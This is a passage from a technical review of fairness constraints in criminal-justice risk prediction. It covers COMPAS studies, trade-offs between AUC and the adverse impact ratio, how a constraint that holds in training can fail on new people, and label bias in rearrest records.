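In *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, Xu (2026) trained neural networks on the 5,278 Black and white defendants in the smaller COMPAS file and tested them with five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. Xu limited the error-rate gap, defined as the average of the gaps in false positive and false negative rates. It is unclear whether race was an input in these runs.

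For each limit, the table gives the best AUC and the best accuracy that Xu's method reached, and the best AUC of all the methods in the comparison:

| Limit on error-rate gap | AUC, Xu's method | Accuracy, Xu's method | Best AUC, any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.697 | 0.565 | 0.703 |
| 0.02 | 0.697 | 0.560 | 0.700 |
| 0.01 | 0.697 | 0.546 | 0.697 |

The strictest limit does not lower AUC with Xu's method, and lowers it by 0.006 if the developer may choose the best method at each limit. It lowers accuracy by two percentage points. An accuracy of 55% looks very low for a model with an AUC of 0.70, given that Lin and Booth's models reached 68%.

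Xu's accuracy is low even without a fairness limit, mostly because Xu turned scores into labels at random. A person with a predicted risk of 60% has a 60% chance of being flagged. If 60% of such people do reoffend, the label is correct with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, whereas always flagging them would be correct 60% of the time.

Moving every score closer to 0.5 then lowers accuracy further without affecting AUC. Suppose a model's random labels are 57% accurate and its error-rate gap is 0.10. Halving every score's distance from 0.5 has these effects:

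- The order of the scores stays the same, so the AUC does too.
- Accuracy falls from 57% to 53.5%, halfway to a coin toss.
- The error-rate gap falls from 0.10 to 0.05, because each group's error rates also move halfway to 50%.

A model can thus reduce this kind of gap just by moving its scores closer to 0.5, without changing how it ranks people. This probably explains some of the reduction in Xu's experiment, but it can't explain all of it. Between the loosest and strictest limits in the table, accuracy's margin over 50% shrank by about 30%, while the gap shrank by about 80%. If the scores had only moved closer to 0.5, both would have shrunk by the same proportion.

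The penalty itself accounts for the rest. It estimates how much a prediction reveals about race among people with the same outcome. In training, Xu computes it from the average predicted probabilities of reoffenders and non-reoffenders in each racial group. The penalty is zero if the two racial groups have the same average for each outcome. As with the covariance limit of Zafar and colleagues, equal averages do not guarantee that the same share of each group scores above a threshold.

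In Xu's results, the gap in error rates depends on whether labels are random or set by an ordinary threshold. The setting with an AUC of 0.697 had a gap of 0.007 with random labels. With a threshold, its gap must have been above 0.05, because the best AUC Xu lists for the method within that limit is 0.525. With a threshold and a limit of 0.01, no method in the comparison did better than about 0.50 on either AUC or accuracy. A court that flags everyone above a fixed score therefore cannot expect nearly equal error rates from the setting with an AUC of 0.697.

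AUC and accuracy also come apart when the threshold moves to an extreme. Xu chose each threshold on the training data to maximise:

accuracy − λ × error-rate gap

With a λ of 8, a gap of 0.10 counts as much as 80 percentage points of accuracy, so the best threshold may be one that gives almost everyone the same label. At this setting, Fair Dummy, one of the methods compared, had an AUC of 0.703 and a gap of 0.023, but an accuracy of at most 58%. Its scores still ranked people well, but the labels produced by the threshold reflected little of that ranking.

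### A programme with a fixed number of places

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) found almost no loss of accuracy from making predictions fairer in a criminal justice programme in Johnson County, Kansas. The county wanted to offer mental health support to people at risk of returning to jail and could reach 500 people in each four-month period. The researchers trained models on jail, police, ambulance and mental health records to predict who would be booked into jail within a year. About 12% of the people in the data were booked within that time, and the share among the models' top 500 was more than four times as high.

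The researchers measured success by precision, the share of the 500 people selected who returned to jail. They measured fairness by comparing recall, the share of people returning to jail whom the programme would have reached, across racial groups. Without an adjustment, recall was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people, so the ratio of Black to white recall was between 0.5 and 0.7.

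The researchers then gave each racial group its own threshold, chosen to equalize recall while keeping the total at 500. They set the thresholds on one cohort and tested them on a later one, which is a harder test than the random splits in the Broward County studies. The ratio of Black to white recall came close to 1. In a first experiment on one period, precision fell by an average of 0.0006 across the models, or less than one person in 500. Over several periods, the change in precision stayed below one percentage point, or five people in 500.

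The loss of precision is small partly because the programme offers help, which makes selection the favourable outcome, and has a fixed number of places. Equalising recall only moves places between people near the cut-off, so everyone well above it keeps their place. Suppose 40 places move from white to Black residents, and 45% of those who lose a place would have returned to jail, compared with 43% of those who gain one. The programme then reaches 0.8 fewer people who would have returned to jail, and precision falls by 0.0016.

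Requiring equal recall also differs from requiring equal selection rates, because recall compares only people who returned to jail. A group with a higher rate of return can therefore still receive more places per person, which a bound on the adverse impact ratio would restrict. The experiment also does not measure any loss of AUC, since the separate thresholds do not change the scores.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the adjustment could reduce precision more in programmes with more places. People who will return to jail are common near the top of the ranking, so a small change in a threshold there can close a large gap in recall. They are sparser further down, so the threshold has to move further. The researchers found essentially the same precision with and without the adjustment for every number of places they tried. But COMPAS flags almost half of defendants at the usual threshold,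 which is much further down the ranking.

Small groups were harder to treat equally. Hispanic people made up about 11% of each period's data, and recall for them relative to white people varied much more over time. Choosing the best model separately for each group made this worse, probably because a model can score well on a small group by chance. When the researchers resampled the data so that Hispanic people made up more than 20%, choosing separately did about as well as using a single model.

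### Why the measured costs differ

| Study | Model | Use of race | What changed | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celis and colleagues, 2018 | Naive Bayes | Training only | Ratio rose, but fell short of strict bounds | Some accuracy (graph) |
| Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020 | Several types | Separate thresholds | Recall ratio from 0.5–0.7 to about 1 | Less than 1 point of precision |
| Vummintala and colleagues, 2024 | Random forest, neural network, ensemble | Input and adjustment | Groups' ROC curves moved closer | At most 2% of accuracy, all datasets |
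| Lin and Booth, 2026, recorded race | Constrained baseline | Training | Flag-rate difference from 0.171 to 0.122 | 0.7 points of accuracy |
| Lin and Booth, 2026, inferred race | Logistic regression | Inferred | Reported difference from 0.171 to 0.132 | 0.3 points of accuracy |
| Xu, 2026 | Neural network | Unclear | Limit on error-rate gap from 0.05 to 0.01 | No AUC, 1.9 points of accuracy |

The largest gap in the 2026 results, between accuracies of 55% and 68%, comes from a difference in metric. Xu scored random labels and Lin and Booth scored fixed ones, so the gap does not imply that one model predicts reoffending much better than the other. The near-zero loss of precision in Johnson County is also partly due to the metric, because precision among 500 people excludes everyone the programme could not have reached.

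The choice of method explains why Celis and colleagues could not reach high ratios on COMPAS. It also explains why removing race-related features reduced the accuracy of Lin and Booth's comparison model more than ten times as much as constraining it on recorded race. These losses are avoidable, so they overstate how much accuracy a classifier must lose to meet a bound on the ratio.

The starting point matters because the first steps towards equality reduce accuracy the least. Lin and Booth's unconstrained model had a flag-rate difference of 0.171, compared with 0.245 for COMPAS, and the constrained models stopped well short of equality. Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who went to a ratio of 1, estimated a more noticeable loss, which is consistent with a trade-off that steepens near equality.

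None of these results gives a dependable figure for the AUC lost when the ratio of favourable rates must be at least 0.8. Vummintala and colleagues come closest because they graph both AUC loss and disparate impact, but their graphs may show results on training data. A developer who needs the figure has to train the series of models and measure the loss.

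## Checking that the ratio and the AUC hold on new people

Each model in the series will usually have a lower AUC on new people than on its training data. Its adverse impact ratio can drop too, so a model that met the bound in training may miss it on new people. Either drop can be large while the other is small, so the developer has to check both.

### A constraint can fail while accuracy holds

Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, produced a clear case with invented data. They generated 2,500 records and trained neural networks on half of them, using the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues. They limited the error-rate gap, which they defined as the larger of the groups' differences in false positive and false negative rates. With a limit of 0.001, the networks had these results:

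- Accuracy was 84.5% in training and 83.8% on test data.
- The error-rate gap was 0.001 in training and 0.275 on test data.

The cause was a subgroup with only about 25 people in the training data. The constraint raised the networks' accuracy on this subgroup from 48% to 81% in training, but only from 42% to 54% on test data, because the networks had largely memorised the people they were trained on. A subgroup this small hardly affects overall accuracy, so the small drop in overall accuracy did not reveal the problem.

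A model can miss the bound on new people even if it has memorised none of its training data. Raising the ratio usually lowers the AUC, so training stops raising the ratio once it reaches the bound. If a model's ratio in the whole population is exactly at a bound of 0.80, its ratio in a random test sample will be below 0.80 about half the time.

Choosing between models makes it even more likely that the ratio will fall below 0.80 on new people. Some models reach 0.80 in training by luck, when their ratio in the population is perhaps 0.77. They tend to have higher AUCs because raising the ratio reduced their AUCs less, so a developer who keeps the model with the best AUC among those that pass will tend to pick one of these.

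### The race gap in the COMPAS data

Chang and Shokri also trained decision trees on 4,302 COMPAS records, with half for training and half for testing. They compared white and non-white defendants and averaged 20 runs:

| Limit in training | Accuracy, training | Accuracy, test | Race gap, training | Race gap, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 60.1% | 0.097 | 0.133 |
| 0.1 | 79.4% | 64.3% | 0.108 | 0.131 |
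| 0.01 | 79.0% | 64.0% | 0.017 | 0.073 |
| 0.001 | 78.7% | 64.0% | 0.002 | 0.067 |

The race gap here is again the larger difference in error rates, not the adverse impact ratio. The strictest limit reduced this gap to 0.002 on the training data but only to 0.067 on the test data. That is half the unconstrained model's gap, so the constraint still helped.

Some of the remaining gap of 0.067 is probably noise. The measure is the larger of two absolute differences, so it is never negative. By a rough calculation, a model with equal error rates in the population would have an average gap of about 0.03 in a test set of this size.

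The table is poor evidence of how much accuracy is lost by adding the constraint. The constrained models were six to seven points more accurate in training than the unconstrained tree, but a constraint can't improve the best possible fit to the training data. The unconstrained tree was therefore a weak baseline.

Training on more records narrows the gap between a model's fairness in training and its fairness on new people. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, trained neural networks on 250 to 2,500 COMPAS records and measured the difference between the groups' average scores. With gender as the protected attribute, every method they tried produced a larger difference on test data than in training, especially with few records. With race, when they penalized the difference during training, it was 0.053 on test data after training on 250 records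 and 0.017 after training on 2,500.

Laakom and colleagues also drew half of each training batch from each group, which cut the 0.017 to 0.005. Their theory suggests why this might help. The upper bound they derive for the train–test gap grows with 1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2), where n₀ and n₁ are the group sizes, and for a given total this sum is smallest when the groups are equal. However, they measured average scores rather than flag rates.

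*Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) gives similar conditions. A difference between groups measured on the training sample carries over to the population if the model adapts little to that sample relative to its size and neither group is vanishingly small.

### Enforcing the constraint on separate data

Lagrangian training alternates between fitting the model and raising a multiplier for as long as the model violates the constraint. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018), Cotter, Gupta and colleagues fitted the model on one half of the training data and updated the multiplier on the other. If the model meets the constraint on its own half by memorising people, it still violates the constraint on the other half, and the multiplier keeps rising. The multiplier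 step has little room to fit chance patterns, however complex the model is, because it sets only one number per constraint.

They tested the method on COMPAS with a neural network that they expected to overfit, using 4,110 people for training and 2,026 for testing. The constraint applied to Black, white, female and male defendants. In each group, the share of reoffenders flagged could be at most 5% higher than the overall share. The results are averages over 100 random ways of halving the training data:

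| Training | Violation on the data that enforce the constraint | Violation, test | Error rate, training | Error rate, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.004 (training data) | 0.046 | 21.6% | 35.3% |
| One dataset | −0.005 | 0.038 | 21.6% | 35.3% |
| Two datasets | −0.003 | 0.004 | 15.4% | 37.8% |

A negative violation means the model did better than the constraint required. The unconstrained model almost met the constraint in training, so ordinary constrained training had little to correct and barely reduced the violation on test data. Training with two datasets nearly eliminated the violation.

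Protecting the constraint raised test error by 2.5 percentage points, or 25 more errors per 1,000 people. In the worked example, a bound of 0.8 caused only about 4 extra errors per 1,000, so protecting a constraint can add more error than the constraint itself. Much of the increase here probably comes from fitting the model to half as many people. Its training error fell while its test error rose, which is a sign of more overfitting.

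The method worked less well on a Google dataset of business listings with 19 constraints, where the test violation stayed at about 0.07. On the Adult income data, where each group's rate had to be at least 80% of the overall rate, the method cut the violation from 0.011 to 0.005 but raised the error from 15.6% to 16.9%. Adult has about eight times as many training records as COMPAS, so the violation was small even before the method was applied.

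Cotter and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the constraint's value can differ between the second dataset and the population. The limit depends on the size of that dataset, not on the complexity of the model, but it is too loose to certify a ratio on data like these. For a required ratio of 0.8 and about 2,055 people in the second half, r × w − b could be roughly 0.19 higher in the population than in that half, at 95% confidence. With w at 0.57, the ratio in the population could then be as low as 0.46, so the developer still needs a third set of people to test the finished model.

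The COMPAS constraint of Cotter and colleagues compares only people who reoffended, so it requires outcomes. The adverse impact ratio can be computed from each person's race and flag alone. When the constraint is a bound on this ratio, the second dataset can therefore consist of recent defendants whose two-year outcomes are not yet known, which leaves all the records with outcomes for fitting the model.

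### How precisely a test set measures the ratio

In the worked example, the model trained to a ratio of 0.8 left 45.7% of group 1 and 57.1% of group 2 unflagged. Suppose a developer tests such a model on 950 people from group 1 and 630 from group 2, which are about 30% of the Black defendants and 30% of the white defendants in the smaller COMPAS file.

The standard error of a rate p among n people is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing it by p gives the relative error:

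- Group 1: √(0.543 / (950 × 0.457)) = 3.5%
- Group 2: √(0.429 / (630 × 0.571)) = 3.5%

Relative errors in a ratio combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 4.9%. This is also the approximate standard error of the ratio's logarithm. Working with the logarithm keeps the interval above zero, and for a measured ratio of 0.80 the 95% interval is:

0.80 × exp(±1.96 × 0.049) = 0.73 to 0.88

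So a test on 1,580 people can't distinguish a model that clearly fails a bound of 0.8 from one that clearly passes. Halving the width of the interval requires four times as many people. With 16 times as many, about 25,000, the interval would be 0.78 to 0.82.

The ratio of flag rates is much less certain when a tool flags few people. If only a COMPAS score of 10 counts as a flag, a test set of this size would contain about 67 flagged Black defendants and 15 flagged white defendants. The ratio would be about 0.34, with an interval of 0.20 to 0.59. Ratios for small groups are even less certain, since a 30% test set would include about three of the file's 11 Native American defendants.

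### How much margin to leave in training

A developer who wants to pass a test at 0.8 has to train to a higher ratio. Let R be the model's ratio in the population and s the standard error of the log-ratio in the test set. The measured log-ratio is above log R − 1.645 × s in 95% of test sets, so the model passes with 95% probability if:

R ≥ 0.8 × exp(1.645 × s)

With s at 0.05, R must be at least 0.87. But the developer doesn't know R, only the ratio on the training data, which has a sampling error too. If the other 70% of the file is the training data, that error is about 0.032. The two errors combine to √(0.049² + 0.032²) = 0.059, so the required training ratio is:

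0.8 × exp(1.645 × 0.059) = 0.88

This assumes the model has not overfitted the ratio. If earlier runs show the ratio falling by 5% on average from training to held-out data, the developer should divide the target by 0.95, which raises it to 0.93.

The margin also reduces AUC. In the worked example, the loss rises from 0.005 at a ratio of 0.8 to about 0.008 at 0.88 and 0.010 at 0.93. A larger test set reduces the margin needed, so collecting more data can preserve some of that AUC.

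### Tests that demand confidence

A measured ratio of 0.80 is weak evidence that the population ratio is at least 0.80. Seldonian algorithms, a family of training methods with built-in safety tests, require stronger evidence. They choose a candidate model on one part of the data and compute a confidence limit for the constrained quantity on another part. If the limit does not satisfy the constraint, the algorithm returns no model.

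For the ratio, a 95% version of this test requires the lower confidence limit to be at least 0.8. With a standard error of 0.05, the measured ratio must then be at least 0.87. The table compares this with simply requiring a measured ratio of 0.80:

| Ratio in the population | Chance of measuring 0.80 or more | Chance of passing the confidence test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 10% | less than 1% |
| 0.80 | 50% | 5% |
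| 0.85 | 89% | 33% |
| 0.90 | 99% | 76% |
| 0.95 | more than 99% | 96% |

The confidence test rarely approves a model whose real ratio is below 0.8, but it rejects two-thirds of models with a real ratio of 0.85. A model needs a real ratio of about 0.94 to have a 95% chance of passing. With a small test set, the developer must either accept a lower AUC to get a ratio well above 0.8 or accept that training will often return no model.

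The guarantee also applies to only one attempt. A developer who keeps adjusting the model until it passes on the same people is using the test data for training. With 20 independent candidates whose real ratio is 0.80, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

### Different splits and retrained models

*A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) tested a range of methods on several datasets, including ProPublica's records. It split each dataset at random ten times, using two-thirds for training and one-third for testing, and found that the fairness measures varied a surprising amount from split to split. *FairPrep* (2019) could not reproduce these results directly but found similar variability when the models used default settings.

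Sampling error alone explains much of this. If a fixed model has a ratio of 0.80 on all the Black and white defendants in the smaller COMPAS file, its lowest and highest ratios on ten random thirds of them would typically be about 0.75 and 0.85. In a paper that reports only one split, the same model could therefore pass or fail a bound of 0.8 depending on the split.

Retraining adds a second source of variation. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) studied it in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* by bootstrapping. They drew people from the training data at random, with repeats, to make many slightly different training sets, then trained a model on each set and compared the models' labels for the same test people. Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two of these models agree on a person's label. It is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly.

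Across 101 random forests trained on COMPAS, about half of the test defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning that more than roughly 18% of the models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter of defendants, the models split almost evenly. The pattern was almost the same across racial groups, so comparing group rates would not have revealed it.

Group measures also varied between splits. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the difference in false positive rates between white and non-white defendants averaged 2.1 percentage points over ten splits, with a standard deviation of 1.8. Cooper and colleagues conclude that choosing between a few models, as most fairness experiments do, is unreliable, and that much of the unfairness reported disappears after averaging over many models.

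That conclusion is plausible for small error-rate gaps, but averaging can remove only the part of a gap that varies from model to model. If nearly every retrained model flags Black defendants more often, the average will too. Cooper and colleagues measured gaps in error rates, so their result does not imply that the adverse impact ratio would approach 1.

One way to make the labels more stable is to train many models, take the majority label, and give no label when self-consistency is below 0.75. In court, the judge would get no prediction for a person without a label. With random forests, the simplest version of this method would leave almost half of the COMPAS test defendants unlabelled. The developer would also have to decide whether to count those people as unflagged, and that choice affects the ratio.

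Repeated splits require fewer resources and help the developer set the margin by estimating how much the ratio usually falls after training. They are less useful for certifying a model, because each split produces a different model and all of the models come from the same few thousand people. Averaging 100 splits therefore doesn't reduce the sampling error to a tenth, and the average describes the training procedure rather than the one model that a court will use.

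### Why the trade-off curve needs held-out data

A curve from training data can suggest that a model meets the bound with no loss of accuracy, even when the constraint has little effect on new people. In the COMPAS experiment of Cotter and colleagues, the training error was 21.6% both with and without the constraint on one dataset, and the model appeared to meet the constraint in training. On test data, the constraint also left the error unchanged, but it barely reduced the violation.

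Held-out data solve this problem only if the developer has not used them to choose the models. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) tuned their settings on separate validation data before testing. Using US income data, they limited the differences in loss between groups defined by marital status. A network trained with a penalty met every limit on the training data but eventually exceeded one on the test data. A developer who tuned on the test set until every limit held would have missed this failure.

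Many published curves connect the best points, such as the highest AUC among all models with a ratio of at least 0.8. Picking these points on the test set makes the curve too high, because each model is picked partly for doing well on those particular people, in either AUC or the ratio.

The bias can easily be as large as the drop in AUC caused by the bound. With 1,580 test people and an AUC of 0.72, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.013. When a developer compares two models on the same people, most of this error cancels. If the two AUC estimates have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of their difference is about 0.004, which is still close to the drop in AUC caused by a 0.8 bound in the worked example.

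Suppose the developer trains 20 equally good models under that bound, and their measured AUCs vary independently around the same true value with a standard deviation of 0.004. The best of the 20 will have a measured AUC about 0.007 too high on average. Comparing it with a single unconstrained model could make the bound appear to raise AUC. The bias grows with the number of models, so a method tried with 200 settings will tend to look better than one tried with 10.

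To avoid this, the developer can choose one model for each bound on validation data, then measure all of them once on the test set and plot every one, including those that miss their bound. The horizontal axis should show the ratio on the test set. To get intervals, the developer can resample people from the test set with replacement, recompute both AUCs and the ratio on each sample, and take the spread of the results. Using the same samples for the constrained and unconstrained models also gives an interval for the loss in AUC. These intervals don't include uncertainty from retraining the models.

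### Testing on a later year

A random split draws the training and test sets from the same period, so these intervals don't account for later changes in policing, charging or the mix of defendants. The ratio, like the false positive rate, can change a lot even when the AUC hardly does. The false positive rate rose sharply in the later-year test of the RisCanvi models.

Suppose police in the worked example begin to record more minor offences in group 1, which raises the evidence x by 0.3 for everyone in that group. The model and its threshold stay the same. The group's favourable rate falls from 0.457 to 0.350, and the ratio falls from 0.80 to 0.61. The AUC rises from 0.720 to 0.724 because the change moves the gap between the groups' scores back towards its best value for ranking. A developer who monitored only the AUC would think the model had improved.

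Mandal, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data*, showed that a change in the population can make a classifier less fair without being obvious. They took a classifier whose acceptance rates for two groups in the COMPAS data differed by at most 0.02, then gave some people more weight and others less. The difference rose to at least 0.2, although the distribution of each feature on its own looked almost the same. If the higher acceptance rate is 0.6 in both cases, the adverse impact ratio falls from 0.97 or more to 0.67 or less.

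Mandal and colleagues can search for harmful weights with linear programs, so the example is closer to a worst case than to a forecast for next year. They also developed a training method that keeps the groups' rates close under many such reweightings, but found that this robustness reduces accuracy.

Testing on a later year gives a more realistic estimate, but it covers only one change over time. A developer must also wait until 2028 to measure AUC on people released in 2026 if follow-up lasts two years. The ratio requires no follow-up, so an agency can compute it every month from new flags. With a few hundred people a month, a single month's ratio is too noisy to judge against a bound of 0.8, but a running total over a year could reveal a fall like the one from 0.80 to 0.61 long before anyone can measure the AUC.

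## Whether rearrest records are the right measure of accuracy

A trade-off curve measures accuracy by how well a model's scores agree with recorded rearrests. Rearrest is a proxy for reoffending, because many offences never lead to an arrest and some people who are arrested did nothing wrong. If police record a larger share of one group's offences, the records have label bias. *Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection* (2024) explains that researchers usually model this bias as a chance that a correct label is flipped, with a different chance for each group. When the records are biased, a model trained under a bound on the adverse impact ratio could lose AUC on them while getting better at predicting who reoffends.

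### How two classifiers can swap places

In *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, Cofone (2025) argues that accuracy is always relative to the outcome a developer chose to predict, so there can be no general trade-off between accuracy and fairness. In *Measures of Fairness for New York City's Supervised Release Risk Assessment Tool*, Lum and Shah (2019) describe a hypothetical case in which half of Black defendants and half of white defendants reoffend, but police rearrest all the Black reoffenders and only half the white ones. A perfect predictor of rearrest would flag Black defendants twice as often as white defendants. It would be 100% accurate when measured against rearrest records, but only 75% accurate for white defendants when measured against actual reoffending.

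The same recording rates can reverse the order of two imperfect classifiers. Take 400 invented people, whose evidence of risk is either strong or weak:

| Group | Evidence | People | Reoffended | Rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Strong | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Blue | Weak | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Green | Strong | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Green | Weak | 100 | 30 | 15 |

With no bound, a classifier trained on rearrest ranks every Blue person above every Green person, because even Blue people with weak evidence are rearrested more often (30%) than Green people with strong evidence (25%). If it flags half the people, it flags everyone in Blue and nobody in Green. A classifier trained under a bound of 1 ranks people by evidence alone, so if it flags half the people, it flags everyone with strong evidence.

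| | AUC, rearrest | AUC, reoffending | Accuracy, rearrest | Accuracy, reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bound | 0.66 | 0.55 | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| Bound of 1 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 57.5% | 60.0% |

By the records, the bound lowers AUC by 0.07. By actual reoffending, it raises AUC by 0.05.

Police here record Blue reoffences at twice the rate of Green ones, and a person's risk of rearrest is their risk of reoffending multiplied by their group's recording rate. The records therefore rank a Blue person above a riskier Green person when the Green person's risk of reoffending is less than twice as high. For example, they wrongly rank a Blue person with a 30% risk above a Green person with a 50% risk, which is 1.67 times as high.

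The ranking of the two classifiers by true AUC can reverse even if the two groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose the rearrest figures stay the same but police recorded more than half of Green reoffences, so that fewer Green people had reoffended. If police recorded 64% of Green reoffences, the reoffending rate would be 31% in Green and 40% in Blue, and the two classifiers would have the same true AUC. Above 64%, the bound lowers true AUC.

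The example also depends on several assumptions:

- Police record a larger share of reoffences in the group that the unconstrained model flags more.
- The model can tell the groups apart, from race itself or from features that correlate with it. Otherwise it could not learn the difference in recording.
- Within each group, recording does not depend on the evidence. If police watch people with prior arrests more closely, the records exaggerate how well prior arrests predict reoffending, and a bound on group rates does not correct this.
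- The bound mainly changes the order of people from different groups, which may not hold for a race-blind model.

### Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's experiments

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, apply the argument to COMPAS. They claim that fairness constraints do not reduce accuracy in predicting violent reoffending, which they consider the kind of accuracy that matters.

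The researchers began with 60,789 rows of COMPAS scores from ProPublica, split equally between scores for missing court, recidivism and violence. Using weighting, matching and a causal forest (a set of decision trees that estimates the effect of one variable), they found that Black people had scores 12% to 19% higher than otherwise similar people. They say the comparison controls for criminal history, but their list of variables, which includes age, sex, marital status, legal status and custody status, has no measure of prior offences. Differences in prior arrests could therefore explain some of the gap.

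They then labelled each score as high or low risk and trained a logistic regression to predict that label. The disparate impact ratio was 0.48 in the data and 0.37 in the predictions. They interpret this drop as the model amplifying the bias in its training data. Both figures are ratios of flag rates, so Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high-risk label in the data and 2.66 times as likely in the predictions.

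This is weak evidence about bias in arrests, because the label in the data is COMPAS's own score. The regression exaggerated a disparity in COMPAS scores, but the comparison does not test whether COMPAS exaggerates a disparity in rearrests. The ratio may also have fallen simply because the regression flagged too few people. Regressions often assign an uncommon label to fewer people than have it, and the ratio of flag rates tends to fall when a classifier flags fewer people, as it did when the COMPAS threshold rose.

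Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also attribute 20.58% of the bias in the predictions to the model and the rest to the data, but the model's share is 17%. The 20.58% figure is how much further the adverse impact ratio is from 1 in the predictions than in the data.

For the constrained models, they used Fairlearn's grid search. In the model closest to equal favourable rates, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 52.5% for Black people and from 81.9% to 78.2% for everyone else. These figures measure agreement with COMPAS's label. To compare the models with rearrest, they turned to ProPublica's two-year file, without the 998 extra recidivists that Barenstein identified. Their counts for 1,244 people, of whom 441 were rearrested, give these results:

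| Model | Black people flagged (of 621) | Others flagged (of 623) | Ratio of favourable rates | Accuracy, rearrest | Rearrested people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run, no constraint | 218 | 82 | 0.75 | 74.2% | 210 |
| Equal favourable rates | 14 | 9 | 0.99 | 65.9% | 20 |
| Second run, no constraint | 296 | 135 | 0.67 | 76.5% | 290 |
| Equal error rates | 156 | 63 | 0.83 | 75.9% | 180 |
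| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 1 | 64.5% | 0 |

The model with nearly equal favourable rates met the constraint by flagging only 23 people, and it was barely more accurate than a rule that flags nobody. The eight-point loss in accuracy is therefore mostly a result of flagging so few people, and it is a poor estimate of how much accuracy would fall if the rates were equal at a normal flag rate.

The model trained for equal error rates is more informative. Its accuracy fell by only 0.6 points as its adverse impact ratio rose from 0.67 to 0.83. But it also flagged half as many people, which tends to raise the ratio by itself, and its error rates remained far from equal. With the constraint, the share of reoffenders it missed rose from 24% to 51% among Black people and from 50% to 72% among others.

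Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that arrests are biased. They cite a meta-analysis in which police were more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones, and figures showing that Black people make up 29% of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users. They conclude that a fairness constraint does not reduce public safety if it corrects for no more than the bias in arrests. They do not measure accuracy on violent reoffending.

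That conclusion is reasonable, but Cofone and Khern-am-nuai do not establish how large the bias is. They note that their estimate of 12% to 19% resembles the 11% racial gap in pretrial detention found by another study. But one figure describes a risk score and the other describes judges' decisions, so the resemblance is weak evidence about arrests. Drug arrest figures also cannot be used to measure bias in arrests for violence. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai could have tested their models on the violent rearrests in ProPublica's data, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues used to estimate how fairness constraints affect public safety.

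This evidence supports the claim that a classifier can become less accurate at predicting rearrest without becoming less accurate at predicting reoffending, but it does not show that constraining COMPAS would have no drawbacks.

### Theory and simulations

Wick, Panda and Tristan, in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested the argument on simulated data, where the true labels are known. They added increasing amounts of label bias or selection bias (when some kinds of people are missing from the data) and measured performance on both biased and unbiased data. The tension between fairness and accuracy disappeared once the evaluation accounted for the bias. According to *How to be fair?* (2024), however, all their fairness methods failed under selection bias except one that also learned from unlabelled records.

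In the published reviews of *Unlocking Fairness* (NeurIPS 2019), one reviewer objected that the method assumes the unlabelled records are fair and that all the experiments used synthetic data. NeurIPS accepted the paper for its ideas, although the reviewers were dissatisfied with its experiments. The simulations show that a fairness constraint can recover lost accuracy, but not how often this happens with real arrest records.

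In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) model two groups with the same true base rate, where the best classifier is wrong equally often for everyone. One group's positive labels then flip to negative with some probability. They prove conditions under which a classifier trained on the biased labels, and required to find the same share of positives in each group, is the best classifier for the true labels.

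For recidivism, a positive label is a reoffence, and the flipped labels are reoffences that police did not record. Suppose this happens only to white defendants. Let q be their share of all defendants, u the share of their reoffences that go unrecorded, and e the error rate of the best classifier. If nobody is missing from the data, Blum and Stangl's conditions simplify to:

1 − 2e > 2 × q × u × (1 − e)

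With q at 0.4, as in the smaller COMPAS file, and an error rate of one third, there are three cases:

- If less than 25% of white reoffences go unrecorded, ordinary training already finds the best classifier.
- Between 25% and 62.5%, ordinary training flags no white defendants, and the constraint restores the best classifier.
- Above 62.5%, the constrained classifier flags nobody in either group.

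Blum and Stangl state that requiring equal flag rates does not work, and they give a counterexample in which people are missing from the data. If half of one group's members are positive and half of those positives are missing, the share of positives falls from a half to a third. The best classifier then has unequal flag rates in the data, so the constraint rules it out.

But unrecorded reoffences change only the labels, not who is in the data, so equal flag rates remain equal. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) gives the exact conditions for equal flag rates, and with label bias alone these match the ones above. In this model, requiring an adverse impact ratio of 1 can therefore undo label bias, while requiring only 0.8 would correct part of it.

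The model is much simpler than real recidivism data. With an error rate of one third, everyone has a risk of either one third or two thirds. Sharma and Deshpande let risks vary, as long as none fall between the two levels. For data with risks in between, they prove recovery in two cases, both with Blum and Stangl's constraint rather than equal flag rates. In the first, the classifier may withhold predictions for people with in-between risks, who would include many defendants. The second requires that the bias be limited and that the best classifier meet the constraint on the true labels and remain the best if people's risks change slightly.

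Real data have missing outcomes as well as label bias. In the New York data, Lum and Shah could compare predictions with rearrests for only 47,370 of 92,004 defendants, because the others were not released before trial. If release depended on both race and risk, the missing outcomes would be of the kind that makes equal flag rates fail in Blum and Stangl's model.

### Problems with COMPAS as a benchmark

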